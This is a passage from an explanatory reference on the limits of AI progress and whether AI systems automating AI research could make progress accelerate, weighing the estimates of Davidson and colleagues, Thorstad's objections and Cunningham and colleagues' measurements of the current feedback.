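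Current AI weather models also have their own limits. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine of them for a simulated year. The models do very well up to 15 days, but over longer periods many become unstable, drift or fail to reproduce the seasons. Better design could correct these failures without changing how far ahead chaos allows the weather to be predicted.

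None of the other domains can follow a logarithm forever either. An oil company can't succeed at more than 100 per cent of its wells, and a chess or Go player can't improve on perfect play. In protein folding, the score for predicted structures rose by 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a rate estimated from just five models. The best model had reached 92 out of 100, which leaves room for only 1.2 more tenfold increases at that rate (calculation for this reference).

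The claim that progress slows but never stops is therefore hard to defend for any single task. It is more plausible for AI as a whole, because people can move on to harder problems once they have solved the old ones. Even then, slow progress would look almost the same as no progress if compute grew by only a fixed amount each year.

### AI that improves AI

All of these arguments assume that AI progress doesn't affect the pace of research. If AI systems did the research themselves, better systems could find further improvements faster, which could offset the diminishing returns.

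According to Davidson and colleagues, this process accelerates only if each doubling of research input more than doubles output. Suppose each doubling of the total research done so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, so the same chips can run 2^r times as many AI researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much work. If r is 1.2, 2.3 times as many researchers share that work, so the doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last. If r is 0.8, it takes 15 per cent more (calculations for this reference).

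Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They give software improvements alone about a 50 per cent chance of causing accelerating progress, rising to about 75 per cent if AI also designs better chips and about 90 per cent if robots build the chips and factories too. These estimates are conditional on AI having taken over the work, and they exclude human obstacles such as regulation. The more physical processes are also slower, since training a model takes months but building a chip factory takes years.

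Distant limits matter most in this scenario. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take less than eight times as long as the first (calculation for this reference). Some limit must stop this process, and the further away it is, the longer progress can accelerate. Davidson and colleagues equate three orders of magnitude of effective compute with one jump the size of that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so their 12 or 13 orders from software alone would be about four such jumps.

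In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth of this kind can last. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

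But the condition already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. To keep the same pace of progress while research productivity fell 18-fold, the semiconductor industry had to increase its research effort 18-fold, or by about 4.2 doublings. Over the same 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of output (calculation for this reference), the same ratio that Davidson and colleagues cite for hardware. These returns are well above their threshold, even though research productivity fell steeply.

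Thorstad is more convincing when he asks for evidence that high returns would last. Davidson and colleagues admit that the hardware ratio would be lower if only thinking increased and equipment did not. Thorstad also points out that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. He cites a 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. He is mainly disputing the claim that machines will soon be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he concedes that more modest advances may not be greatly threatened by ideas becoming harder to find.

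Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback as it is now. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which means that progress speeds up without more human labour or compute, is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort;
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more unit of AI capability;
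- the units of capability gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e.

They set the first at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One more index point must therefore increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

To estimate the actual figure, they start from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported from using Claude. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, so the gain works out to about 9 per cent per point. They consider even that too high, and conclude that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

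Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and both sides of the comparison could easily change. Their slope of 6.5 equals 15 index points per tenfold increase in compute. The Llama families, each trained with one set of methods, give only 9 to 11 points, which would raise the threshold to between 20 and 25 per cent. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that rate and the slope of 6.5, the threshold falls to 7 per cent, which the reported gains would exceed (calculations for this reference).

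Individual productivity is probably a poor measure of research effort. Some Anthropic employees later reported a 12-fold productivity gain to METR, which would suggest much stronger feedback, but measured progress had less than doubled.

Acceleration could also be real but brief. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two algorithms, of which AI can improve only one. If each uses half of the compute, even a perfect version of the improvable algorithm would only double overall efficiency. They call these brief accelerations growth spurts. They also think AI may become much better at tasks with easily checked results, including parts of AI research, without improving as much at most other work.

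### Facts and choices of scale

Some of the disagreement is about how to measure performance, and would remain even if everyone had the same data. Thorstad, relying on Thompson and colleagues, writes that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. In chess, the gain was 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power. The same game results follow a power law when measured in odds, because each tenfold increase multiplied the program's expected odds against a fixed opponent by four (calculation for this reference).

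Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR published one a year later, when it reported that time horizons were doubling every seven months. He could reply that hours of human work don't measure intelligence, and no experiment would settle whether they do. The convergence of small and large developers also depends on the choice of measure, because it is a result about differences in loss. So does Ord's reading of the loss curves, which treats quality as the reciprocal of loss.

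Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers could find out how much revenue responds to better models, whether reinforcement learning takes models past the limits of human text, and how much a shortage of compute for experiments would slow AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of their research budgets AI companies spend on running AI models. They propose some inexpensive measurements, such as asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

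Whether the feedback condition is met is one of these factual questions, although the answer appears to depend on the index used. If Epoch AI doubled every score, the threshold would fall from 15 to about 8 per cent per point and the estimate based on Anthropic's staff from 9 to about 4 per cent. The feedback would still be too weak by the same proportion (calculation for this reference).
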